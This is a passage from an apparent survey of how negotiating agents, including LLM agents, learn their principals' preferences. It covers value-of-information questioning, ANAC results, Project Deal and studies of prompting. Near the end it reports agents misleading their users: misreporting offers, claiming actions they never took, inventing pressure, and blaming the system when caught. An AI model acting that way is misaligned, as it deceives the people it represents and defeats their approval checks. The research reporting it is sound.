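Here Π(*a*) is the share of the agent's belief that remains if the answer is *a*. A yes-or-no question that splits the belief evenly has an information potential of 1, the highest possible. If 90% of the belief favors "yes", the potential is only 0.15, because the agent will probably hear what it already expected. The agent asks the question with the highest potential, updates its belief, and repeats until it reaches its question limit.

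For additive utility functions, Magra and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called OQS-*n*, where *n* is the number of issues. With three issues, the possible weights form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one issue. The algorithm cuts the triangle in half through the middle of its longest edge. It then asks the user to compare two deals, chosen so that the answer shows which half contains the user's weights. It keeps that half and repeats the process.

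In general the algorithm needs the option scores for every issue, but for the first *n* − 1 questions it needs only the best and worst deals. In these questions, the agent asks whether the first issue has more weight than the second, adds the next issue to the side with less weight, and asks again. For the tenant, whose true weights are 0.40 for rent, 0.32 for the lease and 0.28 for furniture, the agent asks two such questions.

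| Question | As a choice between deals | Answer | Share of weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is rent worth more than lease length? | 900 pounds for 6 months, or 1,200 for 12 months, both unfurnished | Yes (0.40 against 0.32) | 1/2 |
| Is rent worth more than lease length and furnishing together? | 900 pounds for 6 months, unfurnished, or 1,200 for 12 months, furnished | No (0.40 against 0.60) | 1/4 |

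No other method can guarantee to leave less than a quarter of the triangle after two yes-or-no questions, but that quarter still covers tenants with very different preferences. Rent must have at least as much weight as the lease and no more than half the total, but furniture could have any weight from 0 to 1. The remaining weights average 0.33 for rent, 0.17 for the lease and 0.50 for furniture, which badly overstates how much this tenant cares about furniture.

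Magra and colleagues compared the guarantee with an agent that asked random questions of the same type, skipping any whose answer it could already work out. With three issues, the random agent did no better than the guarantee in 88% of simulations after one question and 77% after two. With eight issues and seven questions, it did no better in 90%. These percentages count ties in favour of OQS-*n*, and ties are common with three issues because half of the random agent's possible first questions also split the triangle evenly.

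The guarantee also depends on treating all weights as equally likely at the start. If nearly every tenant cares more about rent than about the lease, the agent learns almost nothing from the first question. Magra and colleagues measured only how much uncertainty the questions removed, not whether an agent that knows the weights better also gets better deals.

### Questions that could change the agent's next move

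Knowing more about the weights doesn't always help the agent choose. Suppose the landlord's final offers are again A (1,050 pounds for 12 months) and B (900 pounds for 6 months), both unfurnished. A is better for the tenant if the lease has more than half the weight of rent. This holds for two thirds of all possible weights, but for exactly half of those left after the two questions. The agent is therefore less sure which offer to accept, even though it has eliminated three quarters of the possible weights.

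The agent has time for one more question. Under OQS-*n*, it would ask whether furniture is worth more than rent and lease together. It could instead ask the tenant to choose between A and B. Either question would rule out half of the remaining weights, but one would help more than the other.

| Next question | Expected utility of the offer the agent then accepts | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
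| None | 0.333 | |
| Is furniture worth more than rent and lease together? | 0.354 | 0.021 |
| Would you rather have A or B? | 0.375 | 0.042 |

The gain in the last column is the question's *value of information*. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, define it for a question *q* and a belief *p* as

$$\text{EVOI}(q,p)=\mathbb{E}_r\Bigl[\max_\pi \text{EEU}(\pi,\,p\mid r)\Bigr]-\max_\pi \text{EEU}(\pi,p)$$

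where π is a plan of offers, *r* is the answer, and EEU is the plan's expected utility, averaged over what the principal might want and how the other side might respond. The agent should ask only if this value exceeds the cost of the question. If the agent would make the same move after every possible answer, the value is zero. For example, if the landlord's two offers differed only in rent, the agent would accept the cheaper one whatever the weights, so asking about furniture would waste the tenant's time.

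### Asking for the exact worth of a deal

Baarslag and Gerding assume that a question reveals the exact utility of one deal. They noticed that the agent's problem then matches a puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A person faces closed boxes with uncertain prizes, pays to open each one, and can keep only one prize. Weitzman's solution gives each box an index *z*, defined by

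$$\int_{z}^{\infty}(x-z)\,dF(x)=c$$

where *F* is the distribution of the prize *x*, and *c* is the cost of opening the box. The index is the sure prize that would make the person indifferent between stopping and opening the box. The person should open the box with the highest index, and stop when the best prize found so far beats every remaining index.

In the negotiation, each deal is a box, and its prize is the value the agent can expect from proposing it, taking into account the chance of a refusal. In Alice's software example, the agent already has two proposals, a risky one (worth 0 to 1 to her) and a safe one (0.4 to 0.6). It could also suggest a third deal (0.8 to 0.9), which the supplier may refuse. The talks are nearly over, and the effort of answering each question reduces Alice's utility by 0.2.

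The indices are 0.37 for the first deal, 0.30 for the second and 0.325 for the third, so the agent asks about the first. If Alice values it above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise the agent asks about the third deal and then proposes it. This plan is worth about 0.35 on average after subtracting the user's effort, compared with 0.325 for asking only about the third deal. The agent starts with the riskiest deal because a good answer ends the search, and after a bad one it can still ask about the third deal.

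Baarslag and Gerding tested the policy in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. At costs between 0.1 and 0.7 per question, it earned significantly more than the alternatives, which included asking about every deal, asking at random and asking about the deals with the highest expected value. At zero cost, it did exactly as well as asking about every deal. Above roughly 0.65, the agent asked nothing and broke off the negotiation, because the rules let it propose only deals whose utility it knew.

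Finding a user's exact utility for a deal may take several comparisons, and the agent often doesn't need that precision. Once the agent knows that one deal is worth less than 0.4 to Alice and another is worth at least 0.6, learning whether the first is worth 0.31 or 0.35 doesn't change how it ranks the two.

### Asking whether a deal is good enough

Baarslag and Kaisers allow questions that narrow the range instead, such as "Is this deal worth more than 0.75?" In their example, an agent sells energy from Alice's home battery to a neighbour. Deal *x* is worth a known amount to her, and deal *y* is worth somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent can propose both in turn, and should start with the one it expects Alice to prefer. On average *y* is worth 0.75, so the agent would start with *y* if *x* is worth less than that.

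Suppose *x* is worth 0.7, and the neighbour would accept *x* with probability 0.8 and *y* with probability 0.5. If Alice says that *y* is worth more than 0.75, the agent keeps its plan to propose *y* first. If she says it isn't, the expected value of *y* falls to 0.625, and the agent proposes *x* first. The question raises the agent's expected utility from 0.655 to 0.670, so it is worth asking if the effort of answering reduces utility by less than 0.015. But if *x* is worth only 0.6, the agent proposes *y* first after either answer, so asking doesn't raise its expected utility.

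The agent keeps asking the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and starts to negotiate when no question is worth its cost. Baarslag and Kaisers tested this in three scenarios from a research competition, with ten rounds of offers. Their agent did better at every cost than agents that asked a fixed number of questions chosen to halve the uncertainty. When a question cost less than 6% of the highest attainable utility, it also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing. All the agents chose their offers by the same method, so the difference came from the questions. This is the best evidence that halving the uncertainty is the wrong aim once the talks have started.

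The method looks only one question ahead, because planning whole sequences takes too much computation, so it can stop too early if two questions are worthless separately but useful together. It also needs a fixed list of questions. In the battery example with *x* at 0.6, the list contained only a useless question about 0.75. A question about 0.6 would have had some value, because after a "no" the agent would have started with *x*.

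*Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) lets the agent choose both the deal and the cut-off. It proves that a question has no value if neither answer would change the deal's place in the planned order of offers, which greatly reduces the search. In the battery example, the best cut-off is always the worth of *x*, so the agent is in effect asking whether Alice prefers *y* to *x*. That is also much easier for her to answer.

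In ten competition scenarios with 11 to 1,001 possible deals, this method earned more than asking random questions and more than Baarslag and Gerding's policy, though the differences weren't significant when a question cost less than 0.01. It also beat an earlier method by the same researchers that used a fixed list of questions, but the gains were small, and significant only when a question cost less than 0.035. Choosing the questions took over a thousand times as long as with Baarslag and Gerding's policy.

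Mohammad and Nakadai point out that almost all methods of this type ignore the structure of the utility function. The agent learns about each deal separately, so when it hears that the tenant loves one deal with a 12-month lease, it learns nothing about the others. For an additive function, it makes more sense to calculate the value of information from the possible weights, as in the example with offers A and B, because one answer then improves the agent's estimate for every deal.

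### Learning from comparisons that may be wrong

*Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, 2019) also links the deals to each other, but without assuming an additive formula. A *Gaussian process* gives every deal an uncertain score with a bell-shaped distribution, and correlates the scores of similar deals. When the agent learns that the user prefers dark blue to yellow, it also raises its estimate for light blue.

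The agent asks only for comparisons. Leahu and colleagues allow the user to call a tie or to make a mistake, so an answer shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out completely. If two deals *u* and *v* have true scores *G*(*u*) and *G*(*v*), the chance that the user says they prefer *v* is

$$P(v \succ u)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{G(v)-G(u)-\delta}{\varsigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, δ is the difference the user needs before they stop calling it a tie, and ς is the typical size of their errors. If *v* scores 0.5 more than *u*, with δ at 0.1 and ς at 0.5, the user picks *v* about 79% of the time and *u* about 12%, and otherwise calls a tie.

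To turn a deal's score into a utility, the agent counts how many deals score no higher than that deal. The worst of ten deals gets 1 and the best gets 10. This keeps the utilities within a fixed range, but it treats every step between ranks as equally important. A tenant who finds two flats almost equally good and a third dreadful would get the same utilities as a tenant with evenly spaced preferences, and the agent could take the wrong risks for one of them.

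Each question multiplies the final reward by a discount factor, and the agent stops asking when no question would raise its expected reward after the discount. In a simulation with ten possible deals, it asked about two questions when each one reduced the reward by 3%, and earned 6.5. When questions didn't reduce the reward, it asked ten and earned 7.7. An agent that knew everything about both sides would have earned 8. An agent that asked random questions earned between 4.0 and 4.8, but it was a weak baseline because it also stopped at random, after about four questions even when there was no discount. The simulated user never made a mistake, so the experiment didn't test whether the model still works when users make mistakes.

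*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) allows for errors in the user's answers without assigning them probabilities. It keeps every utility function that would fit the answers if they were corrected within a set limit. This makes a wrong answer less harmful, but the agent must ask more questions to narrow down the utility functions.

### Competitions with incomplete preferences

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. In its main league, agents from different universities negotiate with each other and the organizers compare their average scores. The organizers used to give each agent a complete utility function. In 2019 they gave each agent only a ranking of some of the possible deals, then scored its agreements with a hidden additive function.

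AgentGG won among 21 entries with an average of 0.757, followed by KakeSoba (0.743) and SAGA (0.732). *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best agents used quite different methods to fill in the missing preferences. AgentGG used how often options appeared in the ranking. SAGA used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate utility functions and keeps those whose order best matches the ranking. winkyAgent, which had the highest average product of the two sides' utilities, fitted its function by gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps.

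Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that an agent can reconstruct enough of the true utility function from a partial ranking to negotiate well. But the scores also depend on how well each agent bargained, and they don't report scores for the same agents with full information. The results therefore don't show how much the missing preferences lowered the agents' scores.

Under ANAC's published rules for the 2020 league, each agent started with a partial ranking that included the best and worst deals. At any time it could ask a simulated user to compare one deal with a list of others, but each request lowered its final score by a fixed amount. *AhBuNe Agent* (Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan, 2023) describes the winning entry and gives the results of the five finalists.

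| Agent | Utility before costs | Cost of questions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.6623 | 0.0070 | 0.6554 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.6484 | 0 | 0.6484 |
| Shine Agent | 0.6591 | 0.0187 | 0.6404 |
| AgentKT | 0.6640 | 0.0304 | 0.6336 |
| ANGELparty | 0.6096 | 0 | 0.6096 |

Each question in the tournament reduced an agent's utility by either 0.01 or 0.001. AgentKT had the highest utility before these deductions but lost so much to them that it came fourth. Hamming Agent came second without asking anything. AhBuNe Agent limited its total deductions to 0.05, enough for five questions at 0.01 each or fifty at 0.001. It was designed to ask questions before the negotiation if it knew the order of too few deals, but the initial rankings in all four scenarios were already long enough by its own formula.

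In the last 2% of the negotiation, AhBuNe Agent looked through the other side's earlier offers, picked those that seemed to concede the most, and asked the user where they ranked. If one was good enough, the agent proposed that deal. This follows the logic of value of information without calculating it, because the agent asked only about deals that it might make in its next few moves and that the other side had already offered.

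The table doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the agents also bargained differently. AhBuNe Agent reached a deal in 52% of its negotiations, while Hamming Agent reached one in 70% but with lower utility per deal. The agents also started with rankings of between 10 and 75 deals. A real tenant probably wouldn't rank 50 deals before the first question, so an agent representing one would start with less information and have more to gain from asking.

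### Costs, mistakes and real users

In all these experiments and competition leagues, a program answered the agent's questions, usually by looking up the true utilities. Real users make mistakes, and methods that discard possibilities can't recover from a wrong answer. If a tenant answers each comparison wrongly 10% of the time, the chance that OQS-*n* has discarded the true weights is 19% after two questions and 52% after seven. Our tenant could easily get the first question wrong, since rent and lease are close in weight. A simple remedy is to lower the probability of the weights that conflict with an answer instead of setting it to zero. If the agent assumes a 10% error rate, one "yes" raises the probability that rent has more weight than the lease to 90%, and a later answer can still lower it.

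Some of the questions would also be hard to answer, because people don't usually know offhand whether a deal is worth more than 0.6. Mohammad and Nakadai note that this question is equivalent to a standard gamble, in which the user chooses between the deal and a 60% chance of the best deal. A tenant would probably find it easier to choose between two flats.

The designer also guesses the cost of a question. At our tenant's rate, the 0.2 in Baarslag and Gerding's software example equals 150 pounds a month, which is far too much for one question. Even 0.01 comes to 90 pounds over a 12-month lease. At lower, more realistic costs, the agent should ask more questions, so choosing them cleverly helps less. Baarslag and Gerding's results show this, since their policy did no better than asking about everything when questions cost nothing.

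A constant cost is also unrealistic, because the tenth question in a row annoys people more than the first, and a question during a meeting annoys them more than one in the evening. Baarslag and Gerding suggest that the cost should depend on the user's patience and on how much the agent has recently bothered them, and the 2020 competition rules mention other cost functions as a future extension. A designer could estimate the cost by letting people skip questions and recording when they start skipping.

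The answer to a question can also help in later negotiations. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) applies value of information to assistants that repeatedly carry out web tasks for the same user. An assistant booking a hotel might ask about aeroplane seats because the answer will help with a later flight. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking questions from the assistant's calculation, it asked 1.79 times as many, and its net utility fell by 0.257. A firm's purchasing agent should count such future benefits because it negotiates repeatedly for the same firm, but a letting agent's program that will negotiate for a tenant only once shouldn't.

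Few tests involve people, and those that do compare ways of asking more than ways of choosing the next question. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008) had participants state their preferences in several ways. Most participants preferred the traditional method of rating the properties of a deal. This method also produced one of the orderings of deals that best matched what they wanted, at least with a rule that ranks deals by the most important property first.

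In ANAC's human-agent league, agents negotiate against real people. Each agent faced at least 25 of them in 2019, and Aydoğan and colleagues announced that participants in the next competition would set their own preferences. That makes the payoffs more realistic, but it doesn't show how well an agent can question the person it works for.

Researchers could test whether choosing questions by value of information works better than a plain rating form by trying each method on a different group of tenants. Each tenant would then choose between real offers, and the researchers would count how often the tenant's agent would have picked the same one. Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to combine the parts of both approaches that take users little effort. The agent would ask for a few swing comparisons before the negotiation, then ask the user to choose between offers whenever it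 can't predict which one they would prefer.

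## Getting preferences from interviews and written instructions

A tenant whose agent runs on a large language model may describe the flat they want in a typed paragraph or a few minutes of chat, without ever rating a swing or ranking a list of deals. The text goes into the agent's *prompt*, the instructions that the model reads before it starts work. When the landlord makes an offer, the model reads it together with the text and writes a reply. Unless a developer has told the model to calculate utilities, there are no weights and no reservation value to check.

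When an agent negotiates from a tenant's written instructions, its decisions imply valuations even if the tenant gave none. If it picks a 12-month lease at 1,050 pounds a month over a 6-month lease at 900, it has treated the longer lease as worth at least 150 pounds a month more. If the instructions don't establish that value, it comes from what the model learned in training about tenants in general.

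### What a description leaves out

In free text, people can mention preferences that the designer of a form never thought to ask about. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, wrote down what kinds of task they like. One preferred games and puzzles, and ruled out any task that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or involved recording audio. From a few lines like these, a language model could rank very different tasks for the worker. It could also reasonably guess that someone who won't record audio won't want to record video.

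The worker's description is enough to settle the easy comparisons, but not whether a 25-minute puzzle at $11 an hour is better than a 10-minute survey at $16. The limits in it may also be inexact. Someone who says they never record audio probably has ordinary rates of pay in mind, and might do it for $100 an hour.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent can get a person's preferences wrong. The person may be unable to state them fully or consistently, and the model may misread what the person did state. Better models should misread less, but they can't recover a value that the person never worked out. The difficulty also depends on the task. Someone selling a home mostly has to trade price against speed, while a buyer cares about location, light, the age of the building and much else. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could help by pointing out patterns, such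 as a buyer returning repeatedly to houses near parks. But if people form some of their preferences when asked, the suggestion might create the preference instead of uncovering it.

### Text, numbers or follow-up questions

Suppose our tenant writes, "Rent is the main thing, ideally about 1,000 pounds. I'd much rather have a year than six months, and furnished would be nice." The landlord again offers A (1,050 pounds for 12 months) or B (900 pounds for 6 months), both unfurnished.

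In the simplest design, the software passes this text straight to the agent. Either choice fits the text, so the model's choice is arbitrary and may change from one run to the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. The text also contains no reservation value. This tenant can fall back on a friend's sofa, which they value as much as an unfurnished flat for 6 months at 1,050 pounds. An agent without this information could agree to 1,150 for the same flat. An agent that treats "about 1,000" as a limit could refuse offer A, which the tenant would be glad to have.

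A second design uses the language model only to turn the text into numbers. The model fills in the option scores, issue weights and reservation value, and an ordinary program scores the offers. The model can still set the wrong weights. If it turns "the main thing" into a weight of 0.60 for rent, with 0.20 each for the lease and furniture, the program will choose B, although the tenant prefers A. But the software can convert the weights into money and tell the tenant, "I've assumed that you'd pay up to 100 pounds a month more for a year's lease." A tenant who would pay 240 can then correct the assumption.

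The program also gives the same offer the same score every time, but it can't account for preferences that have no row in the form. If the tenant adds that they couldn't bear to live above a pub, the conversion may drop the remark. The agent should therefore keep the original text and consult the tenant when an offer raises a matter that the numbers don't cover.

Explicit numbers are especially useful to firms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers who were never worth negotiating with individually, which multiplies systematic errors as well as gains. If a purchasing agent's instructions lead it to pay $50 too much for fast delivery in each of 2,000 contracts, the firm loses $100,000. A manager who can see the figure the agent is using might catch the error before the first contract.

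The third design lets the agent ask its principal questions during the negotiation. The agent starts with only the tenant's paragraph, and when the landlord makes the two offers, it asks which one the tenant prefers. The answer is enough to choose between them without any weights. This works only if the tenant is available and the agent notices that the paragraph doesn't show which offer the tenant would prefer. An agent that holds a probability distribution over utility functions can calculate when a question is worth asking, but a language model reading a paragraph has no explicit distribution to use for this.

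A developer can also leave the final decision to the person. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiation. The quality of the interview matters more when the agent is allowed to do more alone. A tenant can ignore an advisor that has misunderstood them, but a delegate that makes the same mistake may already have signed the lease.

### Training a model to ask

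Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of single replies, which discourages the models from asking questions. A rater who compares "I've accepted 900 pounds for six months" with "How long do you plan to stay?" sees one reply that completes the task and another that gives the user more to do. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead judged a reply by how the conversation turned out after the user answered.

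*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to longer conversations. For each reply *m* that the model might give, a second language model plays the user, and the two continue the conversation several times. In simplified form, the reply's reward is

$$R(m)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[S-C\bigr]$$

where *S* is the score of the finished conversation, *C* is a penalty for its length, and the average runs over the simulated continuations. Training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely.

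The tenant's earlier choice between A and B shows why this can favour a question. Accepting the offer that looked better was worth 0.333 on average, and asking first was worth 0.375. A penalty of 0.01 for the extra turn reduces the value of asking to 0.365, which is still higher than that of accepting immediately. Over many simulated users, the model learns roughly when to ask, without the explicit calculation that Baarslag and Kaisers's agent makes. In a trial where 201 people used the trained model for writing tasks, their satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

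*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trains a model specifically to uncover preferences. The model questions simulated users whose profiles it cannot see. A second model, which can see the profiles, writes a good response to each task, and the first model learns from the questions that make it more likely to produce that response. After two rounds of training, its responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

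Neither method has been tested in bargaining, and both rely on simulated users who already have an answer. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice with people who forgot to mention something, but little with people who haven't made up their minds. Asking undecided people to choose between two actual offers probably still works better than asking "How much does the lease matter to you?"

### Project Deal

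Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested interviews as a way to get preferences from people trading real possessions. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees for a week-long market in second-hand goods. Each had a budget of $100, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind, and how their agent should behave. The interviews took less than ten minutes and didn't always produce much detail. Each participant's answers went into a custom prompt for their agent. The agents then posted items, haggled, and closed deals in a Slack channel. They couldn't consult their principals or ask them to approve a deal.

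Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out, and participants didn't learn which market it was until they had completed a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met and exchanged the goods.

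Participants were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where each end of the scale meant the deal was unfair to one side. The ratings averaged about 4, the midpoint.

These ratings are weak evidence that the interviews captured what people wanted. A price can be fair to both sides even when the buyer has no use for the object. Participants also rated only the deals their agents made, so the ratings don't cover deals the agents missed. Well over half the listed items went unsold in the real market. Some owners may have named too high a minimum in the interview, and others may have had something nobody wanted.

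The comparison between the two models gives another reason for doubt.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal. Participants with Haiku got worse prices, on items with a median price of $12, but were not significantly less satisfied. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

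If people don't notice a loss of $2.50 caused by a weaker negotiator, they probably won't notice one caused by a poor interview. Stated willingness to pay exceeds real willingness to pay by 21% on average, or about $2.50 on a $12 item. The interviews could therefore have contained errors of the usual size without lowering anyone's satisfaction.

One error was large enough to notice when the participants met to exchange their goods. A participant received exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modelled his preferences so accurately. The agent seems to have judged his taste correctly, but a second identical snowboard is worth much less to most people than the first. The agent needed information about what he owned as well as what he liked, or it needed to ask him before it paid.

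Gaps in the text can also lead a model to invent facts. One participant offered a free day with her dog, and during the long exchange that followed, an agent explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online. This invention did no harm, but an agent that invents a deadline or a rival offer could lose its principal a deal.

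Project Deal shows that a short interview can supply enough information for agents to trade hundreds of ordinary objects, and that people will go through with those trades. It can't show how accurate the interviews were, because there was no second measure of what each object was worth to its owner. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading mostly cheap things.

The survey could support a better test, because participants ranked the four sets of trades their agents had made for them. Researchers could score each set using the prices the participant gave in the interview, then check how often the participant's top-ranked set scored highest. They could also ask a sample of sellers to fill in a price list with one row carried out for real, then compare the results with the minimum prices from the interviews.

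### Instructions about style and instructions about price

Some participants asked for a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues. Others wanted theirs to lowball and negotiate hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for an aggressive agent, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. When they sold, they got about $6 more, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the remaining difference was about $1 and no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

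The agents did act on their style instructions. One participant asked for the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and his agent maintained it through listings, haggling and a tearful purchase of a broken bicycle. The prices people gave seem to have affected the deals more than the style they asked for, although sellers with higher asking prices may have had better things to sell. It therefore seems more important for an interviewer to get the prices right.

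A much larger study did find effects of style. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for agents that then held over 120,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less of the value in them, while dominant agents claimed more. According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents were also more likely to reach an impasse.

The results don't necessarily conflict. Competitors were trying to win and could revise their prompts after seeing how they performed, while Project Deal's participants mentioned a style once, in a short chat. With only 69 people, Project Deal could also have missed a moderate effect. If warmth leads to more deals at worse prices, "be nice" is partly an instruction to accept a worse price for a better chance of a deal. A tenant who would be homeless without a deal has good reason to give that instruction,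 more so than a tenant with a comfortable alternative. An agent that knows the tenant's reservation value could decide for itself how warm to be.

### The same goal in different words

An experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, shows how much can depend on who writes the instructions. Each participant wrote two prompts for agents that would negotiate over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles, one for a buyer and one for a seller. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off.

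The researchers paid each participant a bonus equal to the average surplus of their two agents, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents both settled at $20,000 would have a surplus of $2,000 on each side and a bonus of $2. Everyone therefore had the same goal, whatever they personally thought of the car. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their own prompts.

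Imas and colleagues found much more variation in outcomes than the randomness of language models would have produced if every prompt had conveyed this goal equally well. Many negotiations ended with an even split or with no surplus, but some prompt writers' agents did consistently better than others across different opponents. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, while embeddings of their prompts (long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) explained 63%. Some of the 63% may be chance, because such long lists can also fit accidental patterns.

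Although the agents had no information about who wrote their prompts, the writer's gender and personality helped predict the result, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves in the same setting.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) introduces the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective. This skill is separate from knowing what one wants. Participants were told exactly what to want, and some still failed to get it. A real tenant must also work out how much a longer lease is worth before writing instructions that lead the agent to bargain well.

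The paper also warns of *specification hazard*, where the principal's instructions are incomplete and the model fills the gaps in ways the principal can't see or predict. A tenant who writes "Get me the lowest rent you can" might end up with 900 pounds for 6 months, unfurnished. This differs from what economists call *moral hazard*, where a human agent has different interests from the principal and can get away with pursuing them, as when an estate agent recommends a quick sale to save work. Specification hazard can arise without this conflict. A bonus for good performance wouldn't have helped the tenant, because the agent did what the text asked for.

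Anthropic acknowledges some tension between these findings and its own. The results differ even on the effect of better models, which made little difference to the car sales but a clear difference in Project Deal. How much the participants wrote may explain this. In the car experiment they supplied a whole strategy, which could help or hinder any model. In Project Deal an interviewer asked everyone about the same things, and the agents had to supply most of the strategy themselves.

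If that explanation is right, a good interview can make up for a lack of machine fluency. Researchers could test this by assigning people values, as in the car sale, and having half of them write a prompt while the other half answer an interviewer's questions. Because the researchers would know the assigned values, they could measure how much of that information reached the agent through each method. The test would not account for people's uncertainty about their own values.

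### An agent that can consult its user

Pan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the third design, where the agent can go back to the user with questions. They varied how involved the simulated user was to find out why having a user to consult produced a 13.7% gain. Some users answered normally in an opening consultation and then replied only with stock phrases, while others gave stock phrases throughout.

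| User | Change in payout | Misconduct toward the user | Misconduct toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, written description only | – | – | 2.6% |
| Stock phrases throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening consultation only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Available throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

An opening consultation was enough for about half the gain. Another test counts against the idea that the agents did better because they learned more about their users' preferences by talking to them. The agents without a user already had the exact preferences in their instructions. When Pan and colleagues gave the same information to agents that could also consult a user, the gain hardly changed, at 24.2% compared with 24.0% for the four models in that test.

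The benefit seems to have come mainly from tougher bargaining. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, and usually conceded less each time. Tougher bargaining raises the payout when two sides divide a fixed sum, but it doesn't help them find good swaps. That may be why the two games where players divide several kinds of goods showed no significant gain. Those games are the closest to the tenant's problem, because whether a deal is good depends on which issues matter more to each side.

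The simulated users also gave clearer tactical advice than most tenants would. In one of those games, the user told its agent to open with a strong proposal, concede water first and keep its exact priorities private. The size of the gain also depended on which model played the user. When the players split $100, Claude Sonnet 5 as the user produced less than half the gain that GPT-5.6 Terra did, though it did better in a bicycle sale. The average of 13.7% is therefore weak evidence of how much a particular human would add.

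Percentage gains also depend on each game's zero point. In the bicycle sale, the two sides' payouts add up to only $100, so a few dollars change the percentage noticeably, and the gain was 12.4%. In the car sale, the seller's payout is the whole price of the car, so the same few dollars change it very little, and the gain was 1.4%.

The table's last two columns show how many negotiations included at least one case of an agent misleading or wrongly pressuring someone. The most common fault toward users was misreporting the state of the talks, which happened in 13.0% of negotiations. Agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't (3.3%) and hurried the user for no reason (2.5%). Toward the other side, they misdescribed earlier offers, invented time pressure or proposed terms outside the scope of the deal.

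Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Longer negotiations give an agent more chances to misbehave, but they explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct toward the other side. Agents that misbehaved earned no more than agents that didn't.

Pan and colleagues also counted how often agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand, which they recorded separately because it can be a legitimate tactic. Agents with a user did so in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent treated it as a reservation value and told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

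Misreporting is a particular problem for elicitation, because an inaccurate question makes the answer unreliable. In one negotiation over books, hats and balls, the other side offered an agent's user two hats. The agent told its user that the offer was two hats and a ball, and the user approved. This approval was no evidence that the user would accept two hats alone. When the software displayed the actual terms for final approval, the agent blamed the system for the difference, and the user refused the deal.

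A final approval step like this one protects the user from a wrong description, but it also gives the agent another chance to supply one. In the four-model test, removing the step cut misconduct toward users from 13.4% to 4.3%, with almost the same payouts. It is better to keep the step and have ordinary software copy the terms from the other side's offer into every question. The agent can add its advice underneath, but the tenant should be able to read the rent, lease and furniture terms without relying on the agent's summary.

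## Turning human judgements into a reward for training agents

An interview or a written prompt can give a trained model one person's preferences. A developer can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, using a *reward signal*, a number calculated after each negotiation. The agent learns only to raise that number, so the number has to include everything the principal cares about. In the best-known negotiation datasets, the researchers chose the reward themselves.

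### The payoffs in three datasets

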